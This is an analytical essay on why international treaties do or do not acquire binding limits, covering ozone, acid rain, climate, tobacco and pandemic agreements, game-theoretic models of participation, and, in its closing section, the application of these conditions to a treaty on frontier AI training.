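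Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to develop vaccines, and the countries where outbreaks begin want a share of those vaccines in return. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Under Article 12 of the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half and selling the rest at affordable prices. The annex is meant to settle how this exchange works, including what companies must sign before they use the samples and data.

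Governments could not sign the agreement until the Assembly had adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force. Because the annex is part of the agreement, a state cannot ratify one without the other. This protects developing countries. If the requirement that companies share vaccines had been in a separate protocol, richer countries could have accepted the duties they liked, such as better disease surveillance, and never ratified that protocol.

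The drawback is that a dispute over the annex delays the rest of the agreement, including measures that hardly anyone opposes. The Assembly asked for a text by May 2026, but at the end of 2025 negotiators still disagreed about basic questions, such as whether everyone who uses the genetic data should have to register and accept terms.

The Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so one state cannot veto the annex. But adopting it over the objections of the countries that host the main vaccine makers would be a poor substitute for agreement. The United States took no part in the final talks and left the WHO in January 2026. The annex can partly make up for such absences because manufacturers sign contracts directly with the WHO, even if their governments have not joined.

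### The tax convention's early protocols

The United Nations is trying a third design for international tax rules. As of December 2026, governments are negotiating a framework convention together with two "early protocols", one on taxing income from cross-border services and the other on preventing and resolving tax disputes. The negotiating committee is due to send all three texts to the General Assembly in late 2027.

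Developing countries, led by the African states, had pushed for the convention because richer countries had long set most international tax rules through the OECD. The developing countries had enough votes to win at the UN, and in August 2024 a committee approved the terms for the talks by 110 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Israel voted against, and EU members abstained. If the decision had required consensus, any of the eight could have prevented the talks from starting. The United States walked out of the first organisational session in February 2025.

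Negotiating the protocols at the same time as the convention reduces the risk that governments will adopt the convention and then lose interest in specific rules. It also lets them see what the general duties lead to before they join. But under the tax talks' terms of reference, unlike the Mediterranean model of 1976, a state can join the convention and decline both protocols. That makes the convention easier to join but leaves the binding rules as optional as under the ozone model.

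Optional rules are a particular problem for the protocol on services. Suppose a software company in state A earns income from customers in state B but has no office there. A tax treaty between A and B lets B tax the company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base in B. If both states join the protocol, they can agree to let B tax some of that income. If only B joins, the old treaty still protects the company unless B renegotiates or ends it. The protocol therefore depends most on the consent of the states where the largest digital companies are based, and the most important of these, the United States, has left the talks.

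## Do weak treaties usually grow stricter? Evidence across many agreements

Most environmental treaties never acquire a protocol. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, followed 371 treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, 85 of them (23 per cent) had a protocol, while 230 (62 per cent) had neither a protocol nor an amendment. Parties had changed the 1979 convention on migratory animals eleven times but had never changed the 1977 treaty against using the environment as a weapon, although the relevant techniques had advanced.

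Neither percentage is an exact measure of how often weak treaties become strict. Some of the 371 agreements were strict from the start, and others were only a few years old in 2015. The count also leaves out COP decisions and gives every formal change equal weight, even if it is trivial or loosens a rule. Even so, a government that joins a vague convention shouldn't assume that limits will follow as they did for ozone.

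### The argument for starting with a soft treaty

Supporters of weak, inclusive treaties argue that membership, and not time alone, makes these treaties stricter by changing what governments want. In their view, officials who meet every year learn more about the problem and each other's positions, and gradually come to favour commitments they would once have refused.

The political scientist George Downs called this the transformational view. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), he attributes it to the international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, who had written about shared rivers, and to Patrick Széll, a British government lawyer. Abram and Antonia Chayes held a related view, that most breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, so help works better than punishment.

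The transformational view leads to four rules for designing a treaty. Nearly every state should be a member. The first commitments should be soft, with few targets or dates. Changes should need near-unanimity, so that no government fears being outvoted. Members should deal with failures by negotiation, without penalties.

Downs doubted that meetings change preferences as often as this argument requires. He thought prices and technology usually mattered more. For example, governments around the North Sea banned oil-based drilling fluids once companies had developed water-based ones. States outside a treaty can also read the same research as its members. And discussion often produces no result, as in the long talks between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus.

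Downs also asked how much more slowly European integration would have moved if France and Germany had begun with a weak agreement acceptable to Britain. They went ahead without Britain, which joined later.

### Downs's test of soft and strict beginnings

Downs and his colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. They scored each one for enforcement and for depth, meaning how much its members' behaviour had changed since they signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague provisions, and ten specified a sanction or another means of enforcement. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement; the correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where the maximum is 1.

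The researchers then picked out fourteen agreements that followed all four soft design rules at signing. They compared these with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later.

The median agreement in the smaller, stricter group was 53 per cent deeper than the median soft one. The difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements, presumably four of the fourteen, appeared to have achieved nothing. The seven strict agreements had increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent, enough to take a treaty from ten members to about 41.

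A common objection to small, strict treaties is that excluded states will resent rules they did not help to write and refuse to join. The growth figure is evidence against this, but percentage growth overstates how much a treaty that starts small has expanded. A treaty with four founders needs only twelve more members to grow by 300 per cent, while one that starts with a hundred cannot grow that much because there are fewer than 200 states.

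Downs developed the argument further with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?* (2000). The 1998 article drew its four design rules from an unpublished version of that work, so the two publications are not independent tests.

One group has only seven agreements, so a different judgement about one or two of them could noticeably change the result. The researchers assigned the scores themselves from published accounts, and Downs called the depth scale crude. The researchers also included only agreements in force, which left out any that had collapsed.

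A bigger problem is that states choose a design to fit their situation. Governments that already intend to cut pollution can agree on a strict treaty, while governments that disagree may manage only a soft one. The strict treaty will then show more change even if its design contributed nothing. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* explains that researchers often call a problem "benign" when states want much the same outcome and "malign" when their interests conflict. Downs reports controlling for the size of each agreement but not for this difference.

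Downs recommended a small, strict start only when the smaller agreement would be worth having by itself. The landmine ban met this condition because many of its members had mines in their own soil. A ban on missile-defence research agreed only by developing countries would achieve very little. His results are good evidence that a soft start often doesn't lead to a stricter treaty, but weaker evidence that a strict start would have worked better for the same problem.

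### The European air pollution convention

The 1979 air pollution convention followed the soft design closely, and its parties did later adopt stricter limits. The convention loosely required governments to try to reduce pollution. Article 9 also committed governments on both sides of the Cold War to the joint monitoring programme, EMEP, and they came to accept its estimates of how much sulphur crossed their borders. Their first protocol, in 1984, set no limits and only divided the cost of this programme.

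In 1985, 21 states signed the Sulphur Protocol, which required each to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign. An equal cut for every state is simple to negotiate, but it takes no account of where the acid falls.

By 1994 the parties had a better method, which used scientists' maps of "critical loads", the amounts of acid that soils and lakes can absorb without lasting harm. A computer model called RAINS combined these maps with EMEP's estimates and the cost of pollution controls in each country. Negotiators began with the aim of closing 60 per cent of the gap between the sulphur that fell on an area and its critical load.

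Suppose a lake district receives 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year and can tolerate 40,000. Closing 60 per cent of that 60,000-tonne gap means reducing the sulphur that lands there by 36,000 tonnes. If 40 per cent of country A's emissions land there but only 10 per cent of country B's, A could do this by cutting 90,000 tonnes, while B would have to cut 360,000. Cutting emissions in A is cheaper unless A's controls cost more than four times as much per tonne as B's.

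The 1994 Sulphur Protocol therefore gave each country its own limits. Germany had to bring its emissions 83 per cent below their 1980 level by 2000. Britain, which had rejected a 30 per cent cut in 1985, accepted cuts of 50 per cent by 2000 and 80 per cent by 2010.

Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) report in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* that Europe's emissions of acid-forming gases fell by 45 per cent between 1980 and 1994. They find broad agreement among scholars that most governments had their own reasons to act. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden were already calling for cuts of 30 per cent, and West Germany, Austria and Switzerland for 50 per cent. West Germans feared that acid rain was killing the Black Forest. France joined them in 1984 after calculating that its nuclear power programme would reduce its sulphur emissions anyway.

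The economist Scott Barrett concluded that the convention "merely codified what states were planning to do anyway". In a 2005 statistical study, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that countries that ratified the 1985 protocol cut their emissions, but they could not detect any effect of the protocol itself.

Britain is a better test of the convention's effect because its government had resisted. Margaret Thatcher's position began to soften in 1986, and in a 1988 speech she called acid rain a serious threat. Benveniste and colleagues think the convention may have helped a little by spreading information and mobilising public opinion, but they give more weight to the end of the miners' strike, the availability of North Sea gas as an alternative to coal, and the rise in the polls of the Green Party, which went on to win 15 per cent of the British vote in the 1989 European elections.

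Most of the cuts required in 1985 would probably have happened without the protocol. The convention more plausibly contributed to the 1994 limits, since no government could have produced the shared measurements alone. But by then Britain was switching to gas, and a 1988 European Community directive already limited emissions from its power stations. The convention's duties clearly became stricter, but it is much less certain how much they reduced air pollution.

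### Comparing treaties with what would have happened anyway

Downs's depth score compared behaviour with the situation at signing, so it would credit the sulphur treaty with cuts that governments had already planned. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, describes a measure that avoids this:

$$E = \frac{AP - NR}{CO - NR}$$

Here *AP* is what actually happened, *NR* is what would have happened without the treaty, and *CO* is the best result for the states as a group. Suppose a treaty's members cut emissions by 40 per cent, would have cut them by 30 per cent anyway, and would have done best as a group to cut them by 70 per cent. The treaty's effectiveness is (40 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.25. If they would have cut emissions by 38 per cent anyway, it is 0.06. Nobody can observe *NR*, so the result depends heavily on how it is estimated.

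This helps explain why scholars disagree about the same treaties. Young finds that political scientists who write detailed case histories tend to credit treaties with real influence, while economists who estimate the effect numerically tend to be more doubtful. Young suggests that the two groups also start with different attitudes towards political institutions.

Two teams examined the question across larger sets of cases. In the first team's 37 cases, the treaty arrangements changed behaviour in half and played a significant part in solving the problem in 35 per cent. The second team studied 172 cases and found that the treaty arrangements had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of those where the problem improved. This figure leaves out problems that did not improve, so it is not a success rate. Both teams counted parts of the same treaty system as separate cases, so climate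 supplied three of the 172.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a less favourable result from a 2022 meta-analysis they did with colleagues. The meta-analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, combined 224 studies of treaties on many subjects. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not.

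The meta-analysis provides little evidence about environmental treaties. It covered only five, two of them with enforcement mechanisms, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. It also converted every result to a z-statistic, which measures how clearly a study distinguishes an effect from zero, not how large the effect is. A real effect can therefore look weak if few countries supplied data.

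The analysis also found larger effects for treaties that fewer states had negotiated. Mathieu Poirier told the magazine Nautilus that members of small groups may have been like-minded already, a problem that Downs's comparison shares. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments. Alternatively, governments may change their policies before they ratify, so a study that starts at ratification would miss the change.

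Benveniste and colleagues searched 696 environmental agreements for ambitious goals that created no legal duty. They found such goals in eight areas of regional or global importance, and asked whether governments had then made costly changes to their policies. Governments had not done so in five areas: fisheries, plant pests, desertification, haze in South-East Asia, and climate change before the Paris Agreement. They did act on oil discharged from ships, but mainly because the United States threatened to impose its own equipment rules on tankers entering its ports.

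In the remaining cases, acid rain and ozone, the goals may at most have encouraged governments that already favoured action. The study tests what such goals achieve, so it doesn't rule out a larger contribution from regular meetings or shared monitoring. Some of its coding is also debatable. It counts the Vienna Convention's aim of protecting people from ozone loss as specific, although the aim has no number or date.

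### How long protocols take, and the treaties without one

The five best-known framework conventions on the environment and health all acquired protocols, but at very different speeds. The years in the table run from the adoption of each convention.

| Convention | Protocol | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Air pollution, 1979 | Sulphur, 1985 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
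| Air pollution, 1979 | Second sulphur, 1994 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Cartagena, 2000 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Nagoya, 2010 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Illicit trade, 2012 | 9.5 | 15.3 |

Ozone, the example advocates cite most, was the fastest by a wide margin. For the earliest protocol listed under each convention, the median wait was 5.6 years until adoption and 11.3 years until entry into force. Collecting enough ratifications to bring the Kyoto Protocol into force took longer than producing it.

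New protocols also do not always strengthen a convention's main duty. The Cartagena Protocol regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms, and the Nagoya Protocol covers access to genetic resources and the sharing of profits from them. Neither limits habitat destruction, the main cause of biodiversity loss.

The table leaves out every convention that has no protocol, such as the 1994 desertification convention, which has gone more than thirty years without one. An average of the table's figures therefore shows how long successful conventions took to produce a protocol, not how long a new convention is likely to take. Another easily overlooked case is the 2002 agreement on haze in South-East Asia, which Indonesia, the region's dominant state, did not ratify until 2014. The coordination centre it required opened only in 2023.

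Statisticians call this selection bias. It distorts explanations as well as averages, because a feature that successful treaties share may be just as common among failures. For example, Laurens and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the treaties that states had formally changed provide for regular meetings of governments. We cannot interpret that figure without knowing how common such meetings are among treaties that never changed.

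In a hypothetical set of 100 weak conventions, 80 hold regular meetings. Of those 80, 17 later gain strict limits (21 per cent), compared with three of the other 20 (15 per cent). Someone who studied only the conventions that gained limits would find meetings in 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that meetings nearly guarantee success.

Laurens and colleagues reduce this problem by including treaties that did not change. Their statistical model estimates how quickly states add protocols and amendments, including data from years in which they added none. At any given time, treaties with regular meetings were about 3.4 times as likely to gain a protocol as similar treaties without them. This supports the case for a standing forum, although governments that plan to add protocols are also more likely to create such a forum.

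Other results fit the transformational view less well. Treaties that began with more restrictions changed more often overall, and weak treaties were no more likely than strict ones to gain a protocol. Scientific and other advisory committees made no clear difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that shared expertise drove the air pollution protocols, though few such committees had data comparable to EMEP's.

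The clearest predictor of change was the share of original signatories that had not ratified the treaty. Each additional tenth was associated with a roughly 40 per cent higher rate of change. Laurens and colleagues suggest that members revise a treaty to win over dissatisfied states, as the ozone parties did when they created a fund that China and India wanted. Such a change can make a treaty more effective by bringing in more states, even if it does not tighten anyone's limits.

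*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 treaties, finds that those with more trade restrictions gained more amendments and more new members. The Atlantic tuna convention restricts imports of fish caught by ships from non-member countries. Owners of those ships pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among those that joined. As with Downs's seven treaties, the governments that accepted trade restrictions may have been more committed from the start.

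## Why states accept binding limits: costs, benefits and participation

A government can accept a treaty's binding limits and bear its share of the cost, or it can stay out. If the treaty protects the ozone layer or the climate, the government benefits from whatever protection the members provide either way. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out what this choice implies for how many countries join a treaty and how strict it is. The theory explains much of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties, but less about treaties on tobacco and weapons.

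### A game with ten states

In a simple version of Barrett's model, *N* identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a state *c* and gives a benefit of *b* to every state, including the one that acts. If *z* states act, the payoffs are:

$$\text{a state that acts: } bz - c \qquad\qquad \text{a state that does not: } bz$$

A state that acts alone gets *b* − *c*. If *b* is greater than *c*, it will act without a treaty. The difficult case is when *b* is less than *c* but *Nb* is greater than *c*. Each state then does better by not acting, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all acted. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

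Suppose there are ten states, *c* is 5 and *b* is 2. A state that acts alone loses 3. If all ten act, each gains 15, but any one of them could then get 18 by stopping.

Now suppose the states can sign a treaty whose members decide jointly what to do and keep their word. Two members would each lose 1 by acting, so they would do nothing, but three would each gain 1, so they would act. If one of the three left, the other two would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain. A fourth state would not join, because that would lower its payoff from 6 to 3. The treaty therefore settles at three members, the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, which is 2.5. Total gains are 45, compared with 150 if all ten states acted.

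Membership is larger when there is less to gain. If *b* is only 0.6, *c*/*b* rises to 8.3 and the treaty attracts nine members. They secure nine-tenths of the possible gains, which total only 10. Neumayer (2001), in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation*, concludes more generally that without help from other issues such as trade, cooperation will be either narrow or shallow.

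The result does not depend on states keeping their word. Barrett also let the game repeat, so that members could punish a cheat by suspending their own restraint for a round while the cheat made amends. With ten members, the nine punishers would each get 2 in that round, but 15 if they forgave the offence, so the threat is not credible. With three members, each punisher would get 2 by punishing and only 1 by forgiving, so the threat is credible. Full cooperation is again possible among no more than three states. Barrett concludes that the main difficulty is getting states to join, since a penalty strong enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating.

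### Adding a trade penalty

Suppose the members also refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken trading link lowers the payoff of each of the two states involved by 0.5. A state's best choice now depends on how many others have joined.

| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

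Once eight states have joined, a ninth that joins gains 18 from the restraint of all nine, gives up 5 by restraining itself and loses 0.5 in trade with the tenth, for a net gain of 12.5. If it stays out, it gains 16 from the other eight states' restraint but loses 4 in trade with them, for a net gain of 12. It therefore joins, and the tenth state then has an even stronger reason to do so.

Reaching eight members is harder, because if only three states joined, each would gain 1 from the treaty but lose 3.5 in trade with the other seven. States can avoid this with a minimum participation clause, under which neither the limits nor the trade ban apply until eight states have ratified. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause may sustain full cooperation, in which case no state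 loses any trade.

The clause has a weakness, because the states that wrote it can change it. Neumayer points out that if too few states ratify, those that did can agree to lower the threshold. In the example, seven ratifiers would get 7.5 each by going ahead without the rest, rather than nothing. A state that expects them to do this can stay out and get 10.5.

Members must also be willing to impose the trade ban. If nine states are in and one is out, the ban leaves each member 0.5 worse off. They will impose it only if trading with the outsider would leave them even worse off, which can happen through leakage, as factories move to the outsider. If each member would lose 0.8 in protection through leakage, the members are better off with the ban, but if each would lose only 0.2, they would rather keep trading, and the outsider can ignore the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and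 the imperative of enforcement*, gives leakage as the reason the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were credible.

A harsher penalty is not always more effective, since it usually costs the members imposing it more too. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo against states outside a climate treaty and found that it could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much countries differed. In some cases the embargo would have held a global agreement together, but members would not have carried it out. Payments among the members could sometimes make them willing to do so.

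Climate trade penalties are also hard to apply. Customs officers can recognise a cylinder of CFCs, but two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on how each factory got its electricity. A cruder tariff would be easier, but states that thought it unfair might retaliate. Barrett adds that parties facing a real penalty may weaken the limits so that they never incur it.

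Penalties work better in trade agreements because they can hurt the offender alone. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed in the 2004 election. He lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. By contrast, Kyoto's ban on selling emission units, if applied to a large seller, would have raised the price for every country that needed to buy them.

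Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the example without trade penalties, joining leaves a state worse off by 3. If nine states are already in, each gains 2 when the tenth joins, and their combined gain of 18 is more than enough to pay it 3. But if three states pay the other seven to join, the three end up with 8 each and the seven with 18 each, so every state would rather be one of the seven. Neumayer warns that the prospect of payment can therefore encourage states to stay out until others pay them to join.

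### Agreements that enforce themselves

Some agreements need neither penalties nor payments because they solve what game theorists call a coordination problem. Governments may disagree about which rule to choose, but none gains by departing from the rule the others follow. Downs gives the examples of rules for bank transfers between countries and for emergencies at sea.

A credible trade penalty can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem. In the example, a state wants to stay out if few others have joined, but to join if eight have. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reach a similar conclusion, but say this is the best that linking trade to a global problem can achieve. A draft text and a conference date can help states join together if each wants to join once enough others do, but they help much less if each would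 rather stay out whatever the others do.

The Paris Agreement relies on pledges and review instead. Barrett (2016) reports a laboratory experiment, also with Dannenberg, in which review led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more. But since 2015, governments' policies have improved more than their pledges, helped by cheaper clean energy.

### What the United States expected to gain

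*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares the costs and benefits of the two protocols for the United States. The Montreal figures are EPA estimates from the late 1980s, which Sunstein took from a later book by Barrett. The Kyoto figures come from *Warming the World*, a 2000 book by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table is in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

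| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Same limits, US acting alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Same target, US acting alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if it had acted alone, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. It therefore did not face a prisoners' dilemma over ozone. But the protection would not have lasted unless other countries also made cuts. The EPA expected ozone to fall by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 per cent under the protocol.

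Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it exempted developing countries. The estimated cost to the United States was $325 billion if industrialised countries could trade emission units with each other, $91 billion with worldwide trading, and $852 billion with no trading.

The discount rate, which sets how much future benefits count today, affects all these results. A benefit of $100 billion a century from now is worth $37 billion today at 1 per cent, but less than $1 billion at 5 per cent. The EPA used a relatively low rate for ozone, which raised the estimated benefits. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower rate could dramatically raise the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases too.

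The Kyoto estimate also leaves out or understates some harms. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, objects that nobody can put a meaningful price on damaged ecosystems or cultures, or predict the odds of a major shift in ocean currents. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explain that Nordhaus and Boyer represented catastrophe as a single probability of losing a quarter of world income, in effect replacing a small chance of an enormous loss with a much smaller certain one. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which people buy even when they expect to pay more in premiums than they will claim.

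Another objection is that American interests alone are too narrow a test. Severe damage abroad would also hurt the United States, and Kyoto was meant to lead to later agreements with wider membership. By Sunstein's figures, Kyoto would still be a net loss of $242 billion for the world as a whole, or about half that if eastern Europe's permit sales count as a benefit. But Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that total benefits should exceed costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible.

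National interest helps explain other countries' positions, though not all of them. Orszag and Dinan list estimates that 2.5°C of warming would cause damage equal to 0.45 per cent of national income in the United States, 0.22 per cent in China and 2.83 per cent in the richer European countries. Europe's higher figure fits its support for limits. India stood to lose the most, at 4.93 per cent, yet refused targets. It was much poorer, and limits on its own emissions would have prevented only part of that damage.

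It is also uncertain how much such calculations influenced governments. In 1987 a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of CFC controls far outweighed the costs, and a senior participant quoted by Sunstein called it a "major break" in the Reagan administration's internal dispute. The evidence of such influence is weaker for Kyoto. *Warming the World* appeared three years after the Senate's 95–0 vote, so senators could not have relied on it. Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little. Magraw, a government official for most of 1992 to 2001, recalls that cost-benefit analysis did not play a strong role. He emphasises hostility to regulation in Congress and the influence of the oil and coal industries. The two accounts partly agree, because industries that expect to bear the costs have the most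 reason to lobby.

Sunstein's approach also produced a wrong forecast. In 2007 he thought it highly likely that most EU members would miss their Kyoto obligations, but they all complied, helped by the recession and purchased emission units.

### How well the theory fits ozone

Barrett argued in 1998 that cooperation on ozone added little, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals anyway. In support of this, a 1997 statistical study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' CFC cuts before the protocol took effect matched what self-interest alone would predict. Neumayer questions this conclusion because governments may have cut early in expectation of a treaty, and because the later amendments required far more than the 1987 text.

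The EPA figures also suggest that cooperation was valuable. The United States stood to gain $2,202 billion more from the protocol than from acting alone, although some of that would have come anyway from other rich countries acting in their own interest. Self-interest can probably explain much of the first 50 per cent cut, but not why developing countries joined. The trade restrictions and the fund probably mattered more to them.

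### Eight conditions

The theory and the treaty histories suggest eight conditions that make binding limits more likely. Each is a claim that evidence could contradict.

1. Gains from acting alone: the states that matter most accept limits sooner if the limits would be worth their cost even without a treaty.
2. Few producers: states agree more easily when a small number of countries and companies make the restricted product.
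3. Available substitutes: limits become stricter after companies can sell a workable alternative.
4. Costly non-participation: reluctant states join when staying out would cost them more than complying.
5. Visible compliance: strict limits last only where other states can detect a breach.
6. Compensation for losers: states that would lose from a limit accept it once others cover their costs.
7. Shared assessment of harm: governments agree on limits only after most of them accept the same account of the damage.
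8. A text with a mandate, a deadline and no single-state veto: talks with all of these produce limits more often than talks without them.

The table's ozone scores are for 1990, after the parties had created the fund. The conventional weapons column covers the current talks on autonomous weapons.

| Condition | Ozone | Kyoto | Paris | Tobacco | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from acting alone | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
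| Few producers | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Available substitutes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Costly non-participation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Visible compliance | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Compensation for losers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Shared assessment of harm | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mandate, deadline, no veto | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
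| Binding limits | Strict, nearly universal | Some states only | None on emissions | Warnings and advertising | None |

Some of these scores are debatable. Ozone gets only "partly" for visible compliance because unreported CFC-11 production went undetected for years. Paris gets "partly" for gains from acting alone because cheap solar power now pays for itself in many places, while cleaner steel and aviation mostly do not. Tobacco's "yes" for visible compliance applies to warnings on packets but not to smuggling.

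### Which conditions can replace each other

Gains from acting alone, penalties for staying out and compensation can partly replace each other. In the game, a state loses 3 by restraining itself, and any of the three can make up that loss. In practice, tobacco warnings mainly benefited the countries that required them, the threat of lost trade helped bring South Korea into the Montreal Protocol, and money helped bring in China and India. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* likewise holds that a deep climate treaty will need "sticks or carrots". Each state whose participation matters seems to need at least one of the three. This is nearly true by definition, because a government that joins presumably saw some advantage in joining. The claim can be tested only if someone estimates the advantage beforehand, as the EPA did for ozone.

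A limit is easier to accept when there are few producers or when substitutes are available, so one condition can partly make up for the lack of the other. Neither is necessary. Armies gave up blinding lasers without needing a substitute because they hardly used them.

Where states can gain by cheating on a treaty, its members seem to need a way to see whether others comply. Barrett's model assumes that every state can see what the others do, since otherwise no member would know when to impose a penalty. Visibility matters less for tobacco warnings, because a government that ignores them mostly harms its own citizens. States may also need a shared assessment of the harm, but the Paris Agreement shows that this is not enough.

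A mandate and a deadline can speed up an agreement that the main states are willing to accept, but they cannot make an agreement worth joining. The Kyoto Protocol had both, and the United States still did not join. Removing the veto has a similar limit. Majority voting allowed a landmine ban to go ahead, but it did not bring in the major military powers.

Comparisons within one treaty system are more informative than comparisons between treaties, because the forum and most of the members stay the same. The ozone parties limited HFCs, which a few companies make, but not nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from farms. Parties to the weapons convention banned blinding lasers but have not restricted autonomous weapons. In both cases, they accepted the limit that required the main states to give up less. Tobacco tax is a counterexample, because governments refused a required rate even though a higher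 tax would raise revenue and reduce smoking in any country that adopted it alone. They seem to have valued control over their own taxes more than these gains.

Five cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. Eight conditions, each either present or absent, allow 256 combinations, and two of the five cases concern the same problem. The conditions also tend to occur together. CFCs had few producers, which made it easier to monitor output, develop substitutes and restrict trade, so the effects of these conditions are hard to separate. Some conditions may also be results of the treaty, since companies invest more in substitutes when they expect limits. Anyone who scores these treaties also already knows how they turned out, which could influence the scores. Barrett considers the starting conditions for ozone unusually favourable, but adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.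 The ozone case met nearly all eight conditions, so its success doesn't show which ones were necessary.

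## Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the training runs that produce them, resembles CFCs in that few companies make it. Those companies all depend on the same scarce equipment. In most other respects, frontier AI is a harder subject for a treaty than ozone was in 1987.

How much harder this is depends on what governments want to limit. Leading states would have to give up far more under a cap on training than most states would under a duty to test new models for dangerous abilities, and most proposals centre on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic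 operation. The eight conditions matter most for a cap of this kind.

### What a state gains by stopping alone

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. A country that stopped AI training on its own would achieve much less, because another country could build the same model a little later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a worldwide halt, but estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but no other country did, the delay might be a couple of years.

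A government that thinks the danger is very large might still stop, even if its rival continues. In an invented example, two rivals face a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if both continue, 8 per cent if one stops and 2 per cent if both stop. A country of 340 million people that stops alone avoids 6.8 million expected deaths among its own people, which would justify giving up a great deal of money. But this argument depends entirely on the two-point drop, and a six-month delay may not produce one and could even raise the risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and a leader that waits for its rival to catch up makes the two closely matched.

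AI companies' behaviour gives some idea of how much restraint a company will accept on its own. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

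Security is an exception because a company benefits from fixing its own security issues whatever its rivals do, and so does a country that requires those fixes. Amodei credits the delay with helping Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 such issues in its systems. A government gains nothing similar from a cap on training unless it both rates the risk very high and believes that its own pause would reduce it.

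### Few developers and a narrow chip supply

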